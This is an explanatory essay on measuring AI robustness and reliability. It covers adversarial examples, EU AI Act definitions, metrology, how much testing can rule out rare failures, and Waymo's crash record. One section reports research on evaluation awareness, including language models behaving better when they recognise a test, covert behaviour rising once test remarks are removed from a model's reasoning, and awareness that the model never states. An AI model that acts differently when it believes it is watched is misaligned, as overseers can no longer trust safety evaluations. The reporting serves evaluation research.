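Yang and colleagues replied that classes of real images may not overlap as they do in this problem. They measured the distance from each image in four collections to the nearest image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. For pictures of house numbers, the smallest distance was three times the attack size after they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy examples. They proved that if classes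 lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change of size up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, and a change that small cannot bring another class closer. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which produced classifiers that did much better on training images than on new ones.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has collected. We can also infer little about the images between photographs from the distances between them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe a small study in which they showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people. They estimated that about 10 percent of the images no longer fitted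 their original label, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255. A classifier that keeps the original label on such an image can count as robust even though a person would now call that label wrong.

Recent theory has not settled whether adversarial training must reduce ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that it does in all but a special case of the paper's setting, even with unlimited data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites an earlier proposal that the loss arises because the models are too simple. The theorem and the proposal are compatible, since the theorem concerns a restricted, linear kind of model.

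### How far scale and data have closed the gap

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with standard ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 percent of ordinary images correctly and 75.3 percent of attacked ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports results for a standard network that is slightly more accurate on ordinary images but fails on every attacked one.

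| Model | Images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (Salvatore and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 94.8 percent | 0 percent |
| Most robust network (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Standard CLIP (Wang and colleagues) | ImageNet | 76.6 percent | 0 percent |
| ΔCLIP (Wang and colleagues) | ImageNet | 74.8 percent | 60.0 percent |

The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Both robust models are larger than the standard models beside them, so the gap of one or two points here may understate the accuracy lost to robustness. The robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best standard one, which reaches 99.5 percent. When Bunzel matched each robust model with a standard one of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four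 combinations of images and attacks. The gap has narrowed over the years, although the robust models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

Part of the improvement comes from training on attacked images from the start. Wang and colleagues did this with a web-scale collection, although they note that adversarial training often needs 5 to 10 times more computing than ordinary training, which already needs a lot. Methods that adapt an existing model need less computing, and they have improved too. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that its method keeps 64 to 67 percent accuracy on unattacked images, compared with 49 to 56 percent for earlier methods.

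Increasing scale brings diminishing gains in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent, about the human level on attacked images. They estimated that reaching it with the methods of the time would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years. Training against stronger attacks can also reduce ordinary accuracy much more than it improves robust accuracy. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), it lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.1 to 77.6 percent and raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points.

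The pattern is similar for cruder changes, such as blur, masks and altered styles. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on a fixed list of these. The rate at which these changes caused errors was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a 10-point drop from data alone would take about 1,500 times as much data. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Data quality mattered as well. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of the one used for its closest rivals.

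Salvatore and colleagues suggest why the problem has lasted for more than a decade. Real photographs of a class vary in roughly 20 independent ways. The images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, so almost any picture is close to one that the network would wrongly label "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such dimensions. This is a correlation, and even the best networks still had far more than 20.

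### Robustness and cybersecurity in European law

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "robustness" in Article 15 as resilience to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, and "cybersecurity" as resilience to deliberate interference by unauthorised third parties. What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls mostly under cybersecurity. If the Act covered a braking system, snow and a failed radar would fall under robustness, and the patterned jacket under cybersecurity.

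Other legal texts divide robustness from cybersecurity differently. The EU's Cybersecurity Act covers accidental as well as deliberate threats, yet the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that Act as evidence of cybersecurity. One of the AI Act's recitals places resistance to tampering under "technical robustness", which Nolte and colleagues think is left over from earlier drafts. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe robustness in Article 15 as the ability to keep working when users or third parties try to defeat a system's safeguards. Nolte and colleagues have the better case because, strictly speaking, only the articles are binding, not the recitals.

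The legal terms only approximately match the technical ones, because the law classifies a change by its cause and a perturbation set does not. Mud and a sticker can alter the same pixels. A worst-case guarantee over those pixels covers both, so a maker could use it as evidence under either legal heading. Jamming the radar is an attack that causes a component fault. Cybersecurity in the legal sense also includes protection against the theft of a model's parameters, which is unrelated to how the model responds to a changed input.

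Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, which may affect how much a provider has to do. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for accidents is slightly stricter because providers have more control over accidents. Neither standard includes a numerical threshold. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question for providers about which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness.

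Nolte and colleagues also warn that the choice of accuracy metric can make a system look more robust. When only one frame in a hundred contains a pedestrian, snow could cut the share of pedestrians that a detector finds from 96 to 48 percent. If nothing else changed, the detector's accuracy over all frames would fall by less than half a percentage point.

### Why fixed attacks give an overestimate

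Robust accuracy counts an input as safe only if no change in the perturbation set causes an error. Even a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ permitted variants at the usual limit, so ruling out errors on all of them requires a proof. Testers instead run a few attack algorithms and count the input as safe if all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find an error that the others missed.

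Measured robustness depends on the attack used. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports a network with 55.8 percent robust accuracy under a common 20-step attack and 50.7 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

The overestimate can be much larger when developers design a defence around the attacks they plan to test. Many attack algorithms find a harmful change to an input by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. A defence can scramble the gradient so that these algorithms fail, even though every input that fooled the model before still fools it. Tsipras and colleagues note that researchers later showed that many proposed robust training methods were ineffective.

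Attackers can also adapt. Suppose a company tests its office agent's filter on 500 known fraudulent invoices and the filter stops them all. A fraudster who can send test invoices will keep rewriting one until it gets through. He chooses his wording after seeing what the filter blocks, so the 500 invoices were not a random sample of what he would send.

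## Measurability and how it differs from accuracy

The filter stopped all 500 known fraudulent invoices, but the company could not tell from that perfect score how many new frauds would get through. People often call such a property hard to measure, though they don't agree on what makes a property measurable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use "measurability" for the share of tasks that it pays to automate or to check. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, tells managers that their subject is whether anyone can reliably check what an AI system produces. Mathematicians mean something else entirely when they call a set measurable, namely that their theory assigns it a size.

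Even measurement specialists disagree about how to define related terms. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its two working groups could not agree on how the next edition should define "measurement uncertainty". One proposal defined it as the doubt that remains about a quantity after measurement. At a webinar, two-thirds of about 450 respondents supported this definition, but half also wanted more justification, and the latest draft kept the old one. One of the groups also held a workshop on AI, which concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

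For decisions about AI systems, a workable definition is that a property is measurable if someone can establish it validly, with small enough uncertainty, and at a feasible cost. Metrology covers uncertainty, social science covers validity, and economics covers cost.

### Measurand, procedure and uncertainty

In the third edition of its vocabulary, JCGM (2012) defines a measurand as the quantity that someone intends to measure. A measurand's definition has to include the relevant conditions. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, a reading taken at 23 °C needs a correction, because steel expands as it warms. "The accuracy of the pedestrian detector" is as incomplete as "the length of the rod". A fuller version would be "the share of pedestrians crossing German roads after dark in 2027 that software version 4.2 detects from at least 40 metres away". Changing the country, year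 or software version changes the measurand.

A measurement procedure describes a measurement in enough detail for another person to carry it out. For the detector, it would cover how to choose the roads, who labels the recordings and what score counts as a detection. Metrologists call repeated measurements precise if they agree closely, but precise measurements can still all be wrong. For example, if the labellers overlook distant pedestrians, every repetition will give the detector the same inflated score.

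Uncertainty is the spread of values one could reasonably assign to the measurand. Suppose a detector gets 9,700 of 10,000 images right, and the images are an independent random sample from the intended conditions. A 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy then runs from about 96.7 to 97.3 percent. If it got 97 of 100 right, the interval would run from about 91.5 to 99 percent.

Some uncertainty comes from how the measurand is defined. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. For example, the labelling rule might leave 100 of the 10,000 images undecided because they show people on scooters. If the detector is right on 9,650 of the other 9,900, its accuracy is anywhere from 96.5 to 97.5 percent, depending on how the 100 are labelled. A larger test set with the same rule would have the same one-point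 range.

How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what the result is for. An uncertainty of half a point may be fine for choosing between two detectors but is far too large to show that one of them fails less than once in a million encounters. JCGM calls the largest acceptable value the target uncertainty. A law that sets no threshold gives engineers little help in choosing a target uncertainty.

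Metrologists also use the word "accuracy" differently, to mean how close a measured value is to the true value. In this sense, accuracy describes the measurement and not the thing measured. A bathroom scale is accurate if its reading is close to the person's weight. AI developers use the word for a property of the system, and so do some metrologists when they write about AI. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, equates an AI system's accuracy with its proportion of correct decisions. In JCGM's terms, a detector's "97 percent accuracy" is a measured value, and the accuracy of that measurement is how close 97 percent is to the detector's true proportion of correct decisions.

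### Whether a test measures the right property

A precise procedure can still measure the wrong property. Psychologists face this problem with intelligence and personality, which they cannot measure directly. They call such a property a construct and infer it from test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate this with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. They judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics but find its link to general logical reasoning less clear. Models also scored much lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

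To find out how common such problems are, the review started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
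| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2 percent |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4 percent |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 percent |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10 percent |

Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8 percent used a contested definition, as with "harmlessness", so only about four in ten of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. Far fewer stated an uncertainty, as metrologists require.

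The review has its own limits. It leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review and everything since 2024. When two experts independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the percentages depend on who assessed the articles. A benchmark can also be valid even if its developers never argue that it is.

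*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that compare scores across many models. For convergent validity, several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly. For discriminant validity, their scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. If mathematics scores followed reading scores just as closely, the benchmarks might be measuring some general ability instead.

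The same checks could be applied to robustness. The robot model coped well with obstacles but badly with a shifted camera, which suggests that "robustness" may not be one construct. One model isn't enough to establish this, because it could have an unusual weakness. If many models showed the same lack of agreement between tests, an average robustness score would have no clear meaning.

### The cost of checking

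Catalini and colleagues add cost to the picture. They model the economy as a range of tasks, each with a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost of verifying task i is:

c(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here t(i) is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, S is the checker's experience, and w is the checker's wage, which rises with experience. A compiler finds some errors in a program within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Long delays are expensive even if checking takes little effort, because someone bears the risk of an undetected error in the meantime. The cost of automation, by contrast, falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow.

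"Agent measurability" is the share of tasks that cost less to automate than to give to a person. "Human measurability" is the share for which verification costs less than the most anyone would pay for it. The "Measurability Gap" is the first share minus the second. The model sorts tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
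| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

For the office agent, matching an invoice to a purchase order probably belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, since a clerk can check the match in seconds. Deciding whether a new supplier is genuine may belong in the Runaway Risk Zone, because it may take months to find out whether the decision was right.

The gap is a poor measure of how much work goes unchecked. Suppose half of all tasks are cheap to automate and half are affordable to verify, so the gap is zero. People can check everything machines do if these are the same tasks, but none of it if the two halves don't overlap. The model also includes a "verifiable share", the tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, which does distinguish these cases.

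These claims come from an economic model, not from data. Catalini and colleagues base their conclusion that the gap is widening on the assumption that computing power keeps growing while human time and experience do not. Software can take over some of the checking, as automated tests do for code, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

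The model is about verifying individual outputs, but measuring an error rate often takes less work. If the office agent makes 10,000 payments, an auditor can check 400 at random. If 12 are wrong, the error rate is about 3 percent, give or take 1.7 points. That may be enough to decide whether to keep the agent, although nearly all of the roughly 300 wrong payments remain undiscovered.

### Four combinations of accuracy and measurability

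Accuracy is a value, such as the share of payments that are correct. Measurability is whether anyone can know that value well enough for the decision they face. Four cases show how one can be high while the other is low.

An office agent may be accurate, and its owner may be able to show that it is. Suppose a company will let the agent copy amounts from printed invoices if it gets fewer than 1 percent wrong. Clerks check 20,000 random invoices and find 40 errors. The estimated error rate is 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.27 percent. The interval is far below the limit, so the company can let the agent do the work.

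A system can also be mediocre but precisely measured. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of pedestrians at night, and a random sample of 50,000 encounters puts the true figure between 79.6 and 80.4 percent. Nobody should rely on this detector alone, but because engineers know how often it misses, they can work out how many pedestrians a second sensor has to catch, or switch the function off after dark and tell drivers.

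The third case is the braking system that fails only once in a billion encounters. It is safe enough, but its maker has no feasible way to show this. If the requirement were one failure in a thousand encounters, several thousand successful trials would be enough to show that the same brake met it. Measurability therefore depends on the requirement, so an engineer who calls a property measurable has to say for which decision.

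Some properties are too vague to have a value. A housing authority might ask how often its agent allocates flats fairly. If fairness means giving flats to those in greatest need, 90 percent of the allocations are fair. If it means giving them to those who have waited longest, 60 percent are. The authority could measure both figures to a tenth of a percentage point without learning how fair the agent is. Unlike the brake, which has a failure rate that nobody can find, the agent has no fairness rate until the authority chooses a definition.

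### Systems that react to being tested

Measuring something can change it. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter that draws current from a battery and so lowers the voltage it is supposed to measure. An engineer can correct for this using the internal resistances of the battery and the meter.

Language models pose a similar problem because many show evaluation awareness, meaning that their outputs or internal activity can distinguish tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

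The reported figure is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript of real use, and guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, the newest model tested did best. Companies have since released more capable models, which may well do better.

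Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. When six models judged real conversations from the same six models, every judge rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model produced a conversation should not have mattered, since all of them came from real use, but it accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in scores. A study that takes its tests from one model and its real conversations from another could therefore mistake a difference in style for evaluation awareness.

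Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell a test from real use, not whether they act on it. Both matter, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a model classes a share r of tests as tests, and wrongly classes a share s of real cases as tests. It breaks a rule at rate a in cases it classes as tests and at rate b in all others. Then:

rate in testing = r × a + (1 − r) × b

rate in use = s × a + (1 − s) × b

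The rate in use exceeds the rate in testing by (r − s) × (b − a). For example, if r is 80 percent, s is 10 percent, a is 0.1 percent and b is 5 percent, the tests show violations in about 1.1 percent of cases, but the rate in use is about 4.5 percent. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1.1 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.5 percent.

The difference disappears if the model can't tell tests from use, so that r equals s, or if it behaves the same way in both, so that a equals b. There is evidence that neither condition holds for some current models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour, meaning actions the model hides from its users, became more common after the deletions and less common when the researchers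 inserted such remarks from another transcript. The effect was partial, but it suggests that recognising a test was one cause of the better behaviour.

Test results can also make a model look worse than it is, so an evaluator can't assume they are always too favourable. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of the research, describes an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests. Deceptive answers fell by an average of about 25 percent, so these models had behaved worse when the prompt looked like a test.

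To correct for the effect, as the engineer does with the voltmeter, an evaluator would need separate estimates of a and b, and so a way to tell in which runs the model recognised the test. The usual method is to look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, checked this method on models they had trained to write code in a different style during tests. After they suppressed every detectable remark about testing in one model's reasoning, it still used that style 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

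The problem already affects safety reviews. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos model and found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6 percent of turns in its behavioural audits. In most of those turns, the model's written reasoning didn't mention it.

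A more promising approach is to make tests harder to recognise, which brings r closer to s. The same overview reports that OpenAI built tests from real user traffic, with identifying details removed, and that models could barely distinguish them from actual use. If developers train on these tests, however, later models could learn to recognise them. OpenAI also describes a broader behaviour, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is given. A model can do this without deciding whether it is being tested, so dividing tests into recognised and unrecognised doesn't capture this behaviour.

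These findings concern language models, so they apply to the office agent more than to the pedestrian detector. A company that tests its agent on a made-up inbox, with tidy invoices from fictitious suppliers, may learn little about how the agent handles a real one.

### Whether the distinction holds up

Accuracy is distinct from measurability, even though developers learn a system's accuracy only by measuring it and a reported figure is incomplete without an uncertainty. A system's accuracy and the estimate of it can change independently. If testers double the number of images used to test a detector, they learn more about the detector without changing it. Retraining the detector changes its accuracy, but a test of the same size remains about as informative as before.

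The objection is stronger for constructs such as "reasoning". Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on how people choose to measure it. This is plausible for reasoning, which may have no true value apart from some agreed test. It is much less plausible for invoice payments, because whether the money reached the right account doesn't depend on anyone checking.

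More effort can make a measurement more precise, but its returns diminish quickly and it can't make everything measurable. Halving the uncertainty from random sampling takes four times as many examples, so reducing the detector's interval from 0.3 points either way to 0.03 takes a million images instead of 10,000. More images also don't reduce definitional uncertainty or stop a model from recognising the test.

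A system can also change before anyone has finished measuring it. Suppose a company spends a year measuring how often its agent pays fraudsters, while the supplier replaces the underlying model every three months. The final figure combines results from four systems, three of which are no longer in use.

The objection is right that the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable properties can move. A clearer labelling rule or a cheaper way of checking can make an unmeasurable property measurable. The judgement that a property is unmeasurable therefore applies to a particular definition, budget and date, and people should revisit it when any of these changes.

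### Proposals for measuring AI systems

Perrier proposes a general measurement theory for AI that would draw on metrology, psychological testing and the mathematics of measurement. One part of it, the representational theory of measurement, sets conditions for when numbers can stand for a property. For example, putting systems on a single scale of robustness requires a consistent ordering. If A is at least as robust as B, and B at least as robust as C, then A must be at least as robust as C.

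This condition is useful because it can rule out a single score. Of the two imaginary detectors compared earlier, one was better under random noise and the other under attack, so neither can be called "more robust" until someone says which changes count. But Perrier's paper is an outline that leaves the formal work for elsewhere and doesn't construct a scale for any property of an AI system. For now, it is more useful as a list of questions to ask about existing scores.

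At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, take a more practical approach. They suggest grading robots, vehicles and other physical systems on levels of maturity, each tied to a kind of evidence. Their example for robustness has five levels:

1. A few informal tests.
2. Documented tests that cover the identified operating conditions.
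3. Systematic tests, guided by measurements, with numerical bounds on performance.
4. Statistical guarantees validated across the operating domain, with monitoring during use.
5. Mathematical proofs about components that combine into guarantees for the whole system, with formally verified safety mechanisms.

The "robustness" levels grade how much is known about a system's robustness, rather than how robust it is. A system at level 2 could handle more kinds of weather than one at level 4 whose makers have established precise limits for a narrow domain. The scheme is therefore a rough scale of measurability, and a buyer would still need performance figures as well as the level.

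The levels also give only an order. JCGM notes that differences and ratios have no meaning on such scales, giving the example of patients rating pain from zero to five. A certifier therefore shouldn't average a level 5 for robustness and a level 1 for privacy to get a 3. Darling and colleagues list comparability across properties as an open question.

They tried the approach on a system that detects drones. So far, the system has been wrong more often when its measured uncertainty is high, which could help it decide when to alert a person. They don't yet know what level of uncertainty should trigger an alert, how much testing is enough, or how to turn a weakness such as "uncertain over forests at dusk" into a maturity level. A certifier would need to know all three to use the scheme.

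In *Getting the Measure of AI*, Hoffmann of the National Physical Laboratory, a metrology institute, calls for metrics based on real-world outcomes and for assurance that continues throughout a system's life. Outcomes are usually more valid evidence than benchmark scores, but they take longer to appear, and in Catalini and colleagues' model a longer wait makes verification more expensive.

*Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025), from the Swiss metrology institute METAS, compares an AI application to a measuring instrument whose readings drift. A buyer can't assume that the application will keep the properties it had when purchased, so Zeuner and Couvreur want it verified before use and at intervals afterwards. Their scheme, which was still under development, has 15 testing steps and covers properties such as transparency and fairness. Manufacturers may supply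 their own interpretation of these properties, so two products could both pass a fairness test under different definitions of fairness.

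## How rare a failure testing can rule out

A short calculation gives the amount of testing needed to show that a braking system fails at most once in a billion encounters. The result is also the simplest statistical guarantee.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. The limit is the value of p at which:

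(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who checks 300 random payments by the office agent and finds no errors can therefore put its error rate below 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 error-free payments. The same rule works for hours of operation, so showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ an hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies, running day and night. One failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of payments or hours tested, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

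The 95 percent means that a system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 percent of the time and pass it the other 5 percent. It is not the probability that this particular system is below the limit, which also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

The rule applies only if the trials follow the operational profile, the system stays the same throughout, and someone notices every failure. Noticing every failure is harder than it sounds. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. To find out, an analyst has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. They also study logs that record when a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or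 raised a false alarm. They found that even when an assessor uses such logs cautiously, the resulting claims can be dangerously optimistic.

### One failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

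Programmers can't avoid impractically long tests by extrapolating from how the failure rate drops as they find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the remaining bugs would be so rare by then that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. A fix can also introduce a new bug, a possibility that extrapolation models mostly leave out.

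Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

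Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, testing the same requirement takes about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Emergency braking is closer to the exception if each trial is a whole encounter with a pedestrian. A hundred computers, each simulating ten encounters a second, would simulate 3 billion in about five weeks.

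In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is right, including the part that decides whether each output was correct. For the brake, simulated pedestrians would have to confuse the detector exactly as often as real ones do, down to the one-in-a-billion cases, and the only way to check that is to observe real pedestrians.

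The requirement of no more than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They objected that certifiers demanded this level but accepted evidence of good working practice instead, because nobody could demonstrate that a system met it.

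### What earlier evidence can add

Testers always know something about a new system before they test it. Its makers may have built similar systems, followed a respected method or proved parts of the design correct. Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates, can take this knowledge into account.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours is:

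t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, and about one chance in a thousand of running a further million. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires having already observed a billion such hours.

An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a strong conclusion sooner, but then most of the conclusion comes from those beliefs. In another of their examples, someone who wants even odds that a system will last a million hours, but is willing to test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test starts.

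A company's past successes are weak evidence that its next product will be as reliable as required. If its method has produced n products that all met the requirement, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the first ten were known to have met the requirement. Proofs help more, but they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

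A more recent method asks less of the assessor. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to autonomous vehicles, the assessor states only a partial belief. The method then considers every full set of beliefs that is consistent with it and reports the least favourable result. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10 billion hours, and wants to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a billion. In the worst case, the other 10 percent of belief sits just above one in a billion, where a long run without failures does the least to count against it. The odds in favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. After n hours without a failure, they are:

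9 × e^(9 × 10⁻¹⁰ × n)

This reaches 19 when n is about 830 million hours, so the prior belief reduces the required testing from 3 billion hours by a factor of less than four. An assessor who started with a 50 percent prior belief would need about 3.3 billion hours, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the testing needed.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested using evidence of good practice to estimate the probability that a program is perfect, rather than to claim that it fails at some particular tiny rate. Careful design and proof fit this purpose because they aim to remove every fault. This could work for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a pedestrian detector that has already made mistakes in testing, because its makers know it is not perfect.

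The lowest failure rate that can credibly be claimed for software depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. In the same article, the pair clarified that they had not proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers often credited them with one.

### Why cars are an easier case

A car maker who wants to match human drivers faces a much less demanding requirement. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the policy institute RAND, started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula as above, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

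At 25 miles an hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, and the human fatality rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 270 times a rate of one in a billion per hour.

Showing that a rate is below a limit takes far fewer miles than measuring it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent. About 96 people would die during that driving. Less serious outcomes are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches them.

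Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive their cars far enough before release to establish their safety in terms of fatalities. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that accurate figures might not be available until a great many of the cars were on the road. One company has now driven about the distance required, mostly by carrying paying passengers.

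### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo runs robotaxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares how many crashes they have had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
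|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95 percent |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82 percent |
| Crash that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82 percent |
| Crash that injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93 percent |
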